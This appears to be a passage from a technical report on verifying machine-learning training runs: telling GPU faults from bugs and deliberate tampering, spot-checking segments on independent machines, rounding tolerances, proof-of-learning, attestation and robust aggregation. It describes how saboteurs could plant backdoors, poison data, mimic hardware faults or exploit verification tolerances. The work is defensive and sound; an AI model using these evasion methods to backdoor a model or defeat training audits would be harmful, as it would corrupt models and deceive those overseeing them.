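Zheng and colleagues argue that if two GPUs run the same deterministic calculation on the same inputs, any difference can be "definitively attributed to a hardware fault". This is true if the code's result doesn't depend on timing and both GPUs read the same data and run the same software, but any of these conditions can fail unnoticed.

Timing is the hardest condition to verify. Zheng and colleagues rewrote the kernels they knew to be sensitive to timing, but they rely on standard PyTorch operations being deterministic under the right settings, and the seven-year-old race condition was in a standard PyTorch kernel.

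The GPUs may also read different data even when their official inputs match. A kernel might read uninitialized memory, or another kernel might overwrite its input, as in the AEGIS case. When engineers first apply Zhou and colleagues' tool to a new model, they also typically find two to ten harmless mismatches, for example in padding that no later calculation uses. Engineers can recognize each of these in two or three minutes, but all of them would count as hardware faults under Zheng and colleagues' rule.

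As for the software, one server may have an outdated driver or an altered library, and file fingerprints won't reveal every such difference.

A single mismatch is good evidence of a hardware fault, but not proof. Zheng and colleagues also look for a kernel that fails repeatedly on the suspect GPU. Testing the same kernel on other GPUs makes the evidence much stronger.

Suppose engineers run the kernel 10,000 times on the suspect GPU and on each of 20 others, with the same verified software. They see five errors, all on the suspect. If a timing bug were equally likely to strike any of the 21 GPUs, the chance of all five errors occurring on the suspect would be (1/21)⁵, or about one in four million. For a single error, the chance would be about 5%. But some GPUs run slightly faster or slower than others and might trigger a timing bug more often, so engineers should also inspect the kernel for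 missing synchronization.

### When every machine is wrong in the same way

SDCHunter, ByteDance's replay system, relies on at least one copy of the calculation being correct. If every copy contains the same error, the results match and the comparison doesn't detect it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit but consider the situation unlikely, because defective GPUs are rare and fail independently.

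Hardware faults are unlikely to make two GPUs produce the same wrong result. Meta estimates one silent fault per thousand devices, so two GPUs chosen at random would both be faulty about once in a million times, and they would still have to make the same mistake.

Software failures on different servers aren't always independent. Thousands of servers may start from the same disk image, so a bug or malicious change in that image reaches all of them. If the error is in the image, 1,000 servers agreeing on a result is no better evidence that it's correct than one server producing it.

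The fast16 malware took advantage of this by spreading across its target's local network. SentinelOne notes that a check on a separate system would have exposed the sabotage. That system's software and network have to be separate too, not just its hardware. When Zheng and colleagues can't settle a disagreement by comparing copies, they turn to "known good" machines and the vendor's tests. A machine that is "known good" only because its hardware passed those tests may still load the altered image and give the same wrong answer.

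A reference run that uses different software can reveal an error all the machines share. Zhou and colleagues matched runs bit for bit between different training frameworks, as long as both performed the same model calculation. The first difference between two such runs can therefore reveal a bug or a malicious change in one framework. An error in a library both frameworks use would stay hidden.

Errors that repeat identically on different machines can still come from hardware. A flaw in a chip's design affects every GPU of that model, and a checkpoint that one defective GPU damaged earlier will produce the same bad results on healthy machines. Investigators should therefore start their tests from a verified checkpoint and include a different type of chip. Different chips may round differently, so that comparison needs a tolerance.

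### A worked example

Investigators can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each cause after a test. They multiply each cause's starting probability by the chance that it would produce the observed result, then divide by the sum of these products so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose engineers have shown that a calculation gives the wrong answer for its inputs, so ordinary instability can't be the cause. They initially assign a 50% probability to a hardware fault, 49% to a bug and 1% to tampering. They run the calculation from a verified checkpoint on three unrelated machines, and all three give the same wrong bits. They then rebuild the software from source code they have reviewed, and the error disappears.

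| | Hardware fault | Bug | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| Chance of the same wrong bits on three machines | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability after this test | 0.02% | 98% | 2% |
| Chance that the clean rebuild removes the error | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Probability after both tests | 0.1% | 73% | 27% |

For the first test, the products are 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 for hardware, 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.245 for a bug and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for tampering. They add up to about 0.25, so the probability of a bug is 0.245/0.25 = 98%. The result from the three machines nearly rules out hardware but doesn't help distinguish a bug from tampering, because both were equally likely to produce it. The probability of tampering doubles from 1% to 2% only because hardware has become so unlikely.

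The rebuild helps distinguish a bug from tampering because it would usually remove a malicious change to the installed program but keep most bugs, which are in the source code. Even so, a bug is still almost three times as likely as tampering, because tampering was so unlikely at the start.

The 27% probability of tampering depends heavily on the assumptions. If rebuilding removes 30% of bugs instead of 5%, perhaps because the old program came from a faulty compiler or out-of-date files, it falls to about 6%. If the initial probability of tampering is 0.1% instead of 1%, the final probability is about 3.5%. Nobody has published data for estimating either number, so the calculation is most useful for deciding what to test next, such as how the old program differs from the clean one.

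Suppose the engineers make that comparison and find extra code that changes the gradients and hides the change from the monitoring system. They might expect to find such code in 1% of cases caused by a bug, perhaps because someone forgot to remove a test, and in 50% of tampering cases. The probability of tampering then rises from 27% to about 95%. Inspecting the altered program changes this probability far more than another numerical test would.

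### Evidence of intent

Investigators can rarely tell from wrong numbers alone whether someone caused them on purpose. If someone had planted the BLOOM bug deliberately, the copies would have drifted apart in the same way. They also need evidence about who changed the system, how and why, though most of that evidence could have an innocent explanation.

| Evidence | Why it suggests tampering | Possible innocent explanation |
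|---|---|---|
| A program that differs from the approved version | Someone may have bypassed the normal review | An urgent fix that nobody recorded |
| Access logs | They show which accounts could have made the change | Routine maintenance, or a shared or stolen account |
| Code that reports false readings | Ordinary bugs rarely hide their own effects | A leftover test that replaced real measurements |
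| An unusual trigger, such as one user's name | Normal training code has no need for it | A debugging condition that someone forgot to remove |
| Missing logs or false file dates | Someone may have tried to hide the change | Automatic deletion, or a copying tool that keeps old dates |

Several of these signs together are much stronger evidence of tampering than any one alone, especially if they come from separate systems. For example, an altered library, a matching login and a search of the monitoring code by the same account would be hard to explain as a coincidence.

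fast16 is an unusually clear case because its code served no plausible innocent purpose. The main program looked like an ordinary Windows service and kept its instructions encrypted, as SentinelOne found. The driver turned off a Windows feature that loads programs in advance, which forced the programs through the part of the system where it could alter them. The installer also stopped if it found security software. Together with the narrow targeting of certain simulations, these features make an accidental bug practically impossible.

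A clean malware scan is weak evidence that nobody tampered with a system. Someone uploaded fast16's main program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, nearly a decade before SentinelOne published its analysis. Even now, only one of those products classifies it as malicious, and with limited confidence.

The tests can destroy evidence. Rebuilding the software may overwrite an altered file, and restarting a server erases changes that exist only in memory. If tampering is a serious possibility, investigators should first copy the disks, memory and logs, then run the tests on other machines or on the copies. They should also limit who knows the plan, since the suspect in the ByteDance intern case reportedly attended the debugging meetings.

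### Imitated faults and false accusations

Someone who knows these tests can try to defeat them. Malicious code could read each GPU's serial number and corrupt results on only one GPU. The error would then follow that GPU to any server with the same altered software, as a hardware defect would. Engineers can expose this by testing the GPU on a separate server with a clean disk image. If the error never appears there in many repeated runs, the GPU is probably healthy.

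A real hardware fault does not rule out tampering, because a saboteur could have arranged it. Someone with access to the equipment might return a GPU to service after engineers had removed it for errors, or lower a healthy GPU's voltage until it made mistakes. Tests would find the fault but could not show that it was deliberate. Investigators would need the equipment records to find out who returned the GPU to service or changed its settings.

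The opposite mistake, blaming tampering for an accidental error, can harm an innocent person. In the worked example, an investigator who treated tampering as proven after the rebuild would be wrong about three times in four. Even if tampering had occurred, the numerical tests would not identify who did it. A false accusation can also leave the real bug or defective GPU in place, so the errors continue.

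At 27%, precautions make more sense than accusations. The company can save the evidence, restrict changes to the training code and ask someone outside the team to review the access logs. These steps do little harm if the cause is a bug. Disciplinary action should require evidence that links a particular person to a deliberate change, and that person should have a chance to explain it.

No public study appears to have measured how well investigators distinguish tampering from faults. Zheng and colleagues tested how well they could find defective GPUs, and Jiang and colleagues tested how well they could detect software errors, but neither study included sabotage. Researchers could measure this by secretly adding hardware faults, bugs and malicious changes to small training jobs, then asking investigators to identify each cause. Some of the malicious changes would have to be designed to look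 like a failing chip, because otherwise the test would measure only how well investigators catch careless saboteurs.

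## Checking a run on independent machines

If an attacker might control the training cluster, its software or one of its administrators, engineers can't rely on checks that run on the cluster. They have to repeat part of the training on machines the attacker can't reach and compare the results.

### Recomputing a sample of segments

A segment is the stretch of training between two saved checkpoints. The checking machines load the first checkpoint, run the same steps on the same data, and compare their result with the second checkpoint.

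The machines that check the run need their own administrators, accounts and network. A separate team should compile the machines' software from reviewed source code instead of copying the training cluster's disk image.

The training team must provide hashes of every checkpoint and batch before anyone chooses the segments. Otherwise, an attacker could prepare clean records for just those segments. The hash at the end of each segment must also match the hash at the start of the next, so nobody can swap the parameters in between.

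If an attacker altered a fraction *f* of the segments and the checkers pick *k* at random, their chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

| Segments checked | Chance if 1% are altered | Chance if 0.01% are altered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 95% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Sampling is good at finding widespread tampering but poor at finding rare changes. If malicious code changed the numbers throughout the run, checking a single segment will expose it. But if it altered only 0.01% of a run with 10,000 segments, there is one altered segment to find. The formula allows the checkers to draw the same segment twice, but even if they never do, they must check 9,500 segments for a 95% chance of finding it.

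An attacker may need to alter only one segment, which they could use to replace the parameters with a damaged or backdoored version. Every later segment will still replay correctly, as *ReplayAudit* explains, because the cluster computed it properly from the altered parameters. Further training might weaken a backdoor, which gives the attacker a reason to make the change near the end of the run. Checkers should therefore always include the last segment.

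Poisoned training text can take up even less of a run. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an Anthropic finding that 250 malicious documents can plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. For most of its training, *OPEN-1B* processed 1,152 text sequences per step, so 250 short documents could fit into one step, although the finding doesn't show that poisoning a single step would work. Checkers can find added documents by comparing batch hashes with the approved data. This takes little computation, so they should do it for every batch.

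### Choosing segments that are more likely to be altered

Checkers can improve their odds of catching tampering if they know what kind of attack to expect. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided a fine-tuning run into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few steps. They calculated how often checks would catch a provider that had poisoned 10% of the training examples. Checking a random 20% of all blocks would catch it 36% of the time. Checking half as many, all chosen from the blocks that read the training data, would catch it 98% of the time.

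*ReplayAudit* uses the training records to rank steps by how much the loss changed and how far the parameters moved, then takes most of its sample from the top 15%. The tests used 200-step fine-tuning runs of a 7-billion-parameter model with five altered steps. A random sample needs 74 steps for a 90% chance of including an altered one. When the alteration was a learning rate four times too high, the ranking reduced this to 19. When the alteration was a skipped update, the ranking raised it to 92 in two of three runs, because none of the altered steps looked unusual.

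An attacker who knows the ranking rule can try to make altered steps look ordinary, so some of the sample should always be chosen purely at random.

### Allowing for rounding differences

Two types of GPU can round the same sum differently even when neither is faulty. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) gave NVIDIA's tensor cores specially chosen inputs to work out how they add numbers. To add 16 products, cores of the Ampere generation add the first eight and then add the other eight to that total. Hopper cores add all 16 together. Both drop digits that are too small compared with the largest number in the group.

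Suppose the first two products are 2³⁰ and −2³⁰, the ninth is 1 and the rest are 0. Under these rules, an Ampere core cancels the two large numbers first and returns 1. A Hopper core has to align the 1 with 2³⁰, which drops the 1, so it returns 0.

One solution is to accept small differences. Hengrui Jia and colleagues did this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), an early method for proving that someone trained a model. The trainer keeps a log of checkpoints, data and settings, and a verifier replays parts of it. Under the rule given in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), the verifier accepts the log if the distance between the recorded and recomputed parameters is at most a tolerance ε at every logged step.

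An attacker can exploit the tolerance because, as with biased gradients, small shifts in one direction add up faster than random ones. For example, honest rounding might shift the parameters by about one unit per segment in a random direction, while the verifier accepts shifts of up to three units. If training neither amplifies nor reduces the shifts, honest rounding moves the parameters by about 20 units over 400 segments. An attacker who uses the full tolerance in the same direction each time moves them by 1,200 units.

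In proof-of-learning, the verifier saves work by replaying only the segments with the largest parameter changes, as Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues explain in *Verde* (2025). An attacker who knows this can keep each change small. Several papers have demonstrated attacks on the method, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). Srivastava, Arora and Boneh attribute the method's weakness to the rounding differences it has to accept (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, 2024).

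In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which tests whether each checkpoint fits its most recent training data unusually well. Srivastava and colleagues report that it resists several known attacks but works only for supervised learning. It also assumes that models briefly overfit to recent data, which may not always be true. *OPEN-1B* argues that both methods could miss a backdoor, since a backdoor needs only a few examples.

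Later work keeps the tolerance but tries to make it tighter. *SciCheck* (2026) uses one to spot-check segments. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate limit for every operation, based on normal differences measured on four types of GPU. For transformers, these limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than those from worst-case theory. None of the paper's attacks succeeded under the measured limits, while up to 2.4% succeeded under the theoretical ones on one language model. But these tests covered finished models, and in training small changes can build up over thousands of steps.

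Jin and colleagues found that the number format matters too. When a finished model ran in bfloat16, normal rounding differences in its activations were often about as large as the changes an attacker needed to alter the output. In float32, the rounding differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. Attacks on the parameters during training needed changes far larger than the rounding error, even in bfloat16. A single change that large should be detectable, but an attacker might divide it into many small ones.

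### Forcing identical results

The other solution is to make honest machines produce the same bits. Srivastava and colleagues do this by computing each layer in float64 and rounding its outputs to float32. Two GPUs usually differ only in the last digits of the float64 result, so the rounded numbers match. They can still differ when a value is close to a rounding boundary. If the machines were rounding to whole numbers, for example, one might get 2.4999 and round it to 2, while the other gets 2.5001 and rounds it to 3.

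The trainer therefore records whether it rounded such values up or down, and the auditor copies that choice if its own result lies on the other side of the boundary. In tests of this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical models when training an image classifier with 23 million parameters and when fine-tuning a GPT-2 model with 117 million (Arun and colleagues incorrectly give 1.5 billion).

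The record would be very large for a big run. The record for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step for batches of 512 tokens, or 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a batch of 4.7 million tokens would take about 180 gigabytes per step, and a larger model would take more. The auditor used only 20 to 25 of the recorded choices per step, but nobody can yet predict which ones it will need.

A dishonest trainer could also choose the rounding directions to its advantage. With 20 free choices, it could pick from about a million versions of a step. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a small risk, because every version uses the approved data and settings, and rounding changes the model less than shuffling the data does. But the 2021 experiments on data order showed that a deliberately chosen order can do much more harm than a random one, and an attacker would choose the rounding directions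 deliberately too.

If the auditor's final model differs from the trainer's, they need to find where the two runs diverged. Both store their checkpoint hashes in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. They can find the first mismatch among 100,000 checkpoints in 17 comparisons by working down the tree from that last hash. A judge then repeats only the training between the last matching checkpoint and the first mismatched one.

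Arun and colleagues narrow a dispute further, to one operation. In their system, two or more providers train the same model, and a referee with little computing power decides between them. For a run of 8,000 steps, each provider might first send 20 checkpoint hashes, 400 steps apart. Both then rerun the first interval where their hashes differ and send hashes 20 steps apart. They rerun the first 20-step interval that differs to find the step where their results diverge. In total, each provider reruns about 5% of the training.

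The providers then send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ and checks whether both providers used the right operation and inputs. If they did, the referee repeats that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. This identifies the wrong result if at least one provider is honest. If all of them are dishonest, the referee can still accept a wrong model. Providers that share a data center might also share a fault.

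Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that adds numbers in the same order on every GPU so that the results are bitwise identical. The 2025 version works only in float32 and on one GPU at a time. Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, later extended it for *OPEN-1B*.

| System | How it gets identical results | Hardware that can check the run | Largest model tested | Reported cost to the trainer |
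|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReplayAudit* | Deterministic settings | Same type of GPU and same software | 14 billion parameters, fine-tuning | 13–50% more time for a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Recorded rounding directions | Other NVIDIA GPUs | 117 million parameters, fine-tuning | 20–40% more time, plus the rounding record |
| Arun and colleagues | Fixed order in float32 | Other NVIDIA GPUs | 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning | 67% more time for a 1-billion-parameter model on an A100, 374% on an older T4 |
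| *OPEN-1B* | Fixed order, with 8-bit integers in the large multiplications | NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple chips | 1.6 billion parameters, full training run | 5.2–6.8 times the running time |

Float32 tests understate how much RepOps would slow a normal run. In bfloat16, Gensyn's version was about 12 times slower than standard PyTorch on one server. Tensor cores probably explain much of the gap, since PyTorch can use them at full speed, but a library can't change the order in which they add numbers. Integer sums avoid this problem because they are exact in any order, and Gensyn's 8-bit version was nearly twice as fast as its bfloat16 version.

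Gensyn also shows how a small machine can check a large cluster. Its audit program computes each GPU's share of a step in turn and adds the gradients in the order the cluster used. At the speed the training servers reached, one H100 GPU would need about 15 minutes per step and more than two years for the whole run. But Gensyn published checkpoints 100 steps apart, so about 810 auditors with one H100 each could check the whole run in roughly a day.

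Badash and colleagues have written software that reproduces the tensor cores' arithmetic on an ordinary processor. It may eventually spare the trainer any extra work, because the original run needs no changes. In 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices, every result matched the GPU's exactly. They have not yet used it to replay a whole model, and operations such as attention need further work.

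A cryptographic proof would let a client check the training without repeating it, but producing one takes far too long. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 minutes for one training step of a small image model. Their own method took six seconds for training and auditing combined.

A company that checks its own runs can use a separate cluster with the same type of GPU. This requires only ordinary deterministic settings. The company should also repeat a few segments on different hardware, in case all GPUs of that type share a design flaw.

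Even an exact match shows only that the run followed the declared recipe. During development, Gensyn found that its attention code was producing zero gradients for all queries. Any machine replaying that code would have produced the same zeros. Poisoned text in the approved dataset would also pass the check. Banerjee and Aarne consider data poisoning the main way to attack a model's integrity.

### Signed builds and attestation

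A signed build helps prevent anyone from replacing an approved program. The build system compiles the reviewed source code and signs a hash of the result with a secret key, and the training machines refuse to run programs without a valid signature. This would block an edited library on one server, but not an attacker who controls the build system or has stolen the key. If the compiler always produces the same output from the same source, a second team can guard against a compromised build system by compiling the code separately and comparing the files.

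Hardware attestation lets someone remotely check what software a machine has loaded. The hardware computes a hash of the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key stored in the chip. The remote checker compares the signed hash with the hash of the approved software. Confidential computing adds an enclave, a protected area of memory that the operating system and administrators can't read or change.

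These methods show which code started, but not that the code is correct or that the chip calculates correctly. An attacker might still exploit a flaw in the code after it starts, and a GPU with a defective matrix unit can produce a valid attestation and wrong numbers. Srivastava and colleagues also warn that an attacker who extracts the attestation key from even one GPU can defeat the guarantee.

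Enclaves can also be slow and short of memory. In tests by Jin and colleagues, training a small image model entirely inside one took 211 seconds instead of 7. They therefore train on ordinary GPUs, record the numbers entering and leaving each block, and use an enclave only to recompute the blocks a client selects. The client can check the work without seeing the model's parameters.

For a model with 14 billion parameters, recording made fine-tuning 11–28% slower, and checking one block took 30 seconds to two minutes. The records took up 179–304 gigabytes for only 2,048 training examples, so recording a full pretraining run would be hard.

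### Limiting one replica's influence

Some training systems try to limit the damage from a bad replica during the run by replacing gradient averaging with a rule that largely ignores extreme values. The simplest such rule is the coordinate median, which takes the median of the replicas' values for each gradient element. If five replicas compute 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1,000 for an element, the average is about 201, but the median is 1.1.

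Krum, which Peva Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, picks the gradient closest to its neighbors. With *n* replicas, of which up to *b* may be bad, it sums the squared distances from each gradient to its *n* − *b* − 2 nearest neighbors and picks the gradient with the smallest sum. In the example, *n* = 5 and *b* = 1, so each sum covers two neighbors. The sum is 0.02 for 1.0 and at least 0.05 for the others, so Krum picks 1.0.

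Both rules assume that most replicas are honest (Krum requires *n* > 2*b* + 2) and that honest gradients are similar. Neither reliably stops an attacker who keeps a false gradient within the normal spread.

Krum and the median also lose some of the benefit of averaging. Averaging 100 replicas reduces random variation to a tenth of one replica's, while Krum keeps only one of the 100 gradients. The median loses less, with about 25% more variation than the average if the values follow a normal distribution. Both methods also need a different communication step, because an all-reduce delivers only the sum of the gradients.

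No published account of a large run on a single company's cluster appears to describe using either rule. This is probably because of these drawbacks, and because someone who can alter one replica on such a cluster can often also change the shared training code, including the rule itself.
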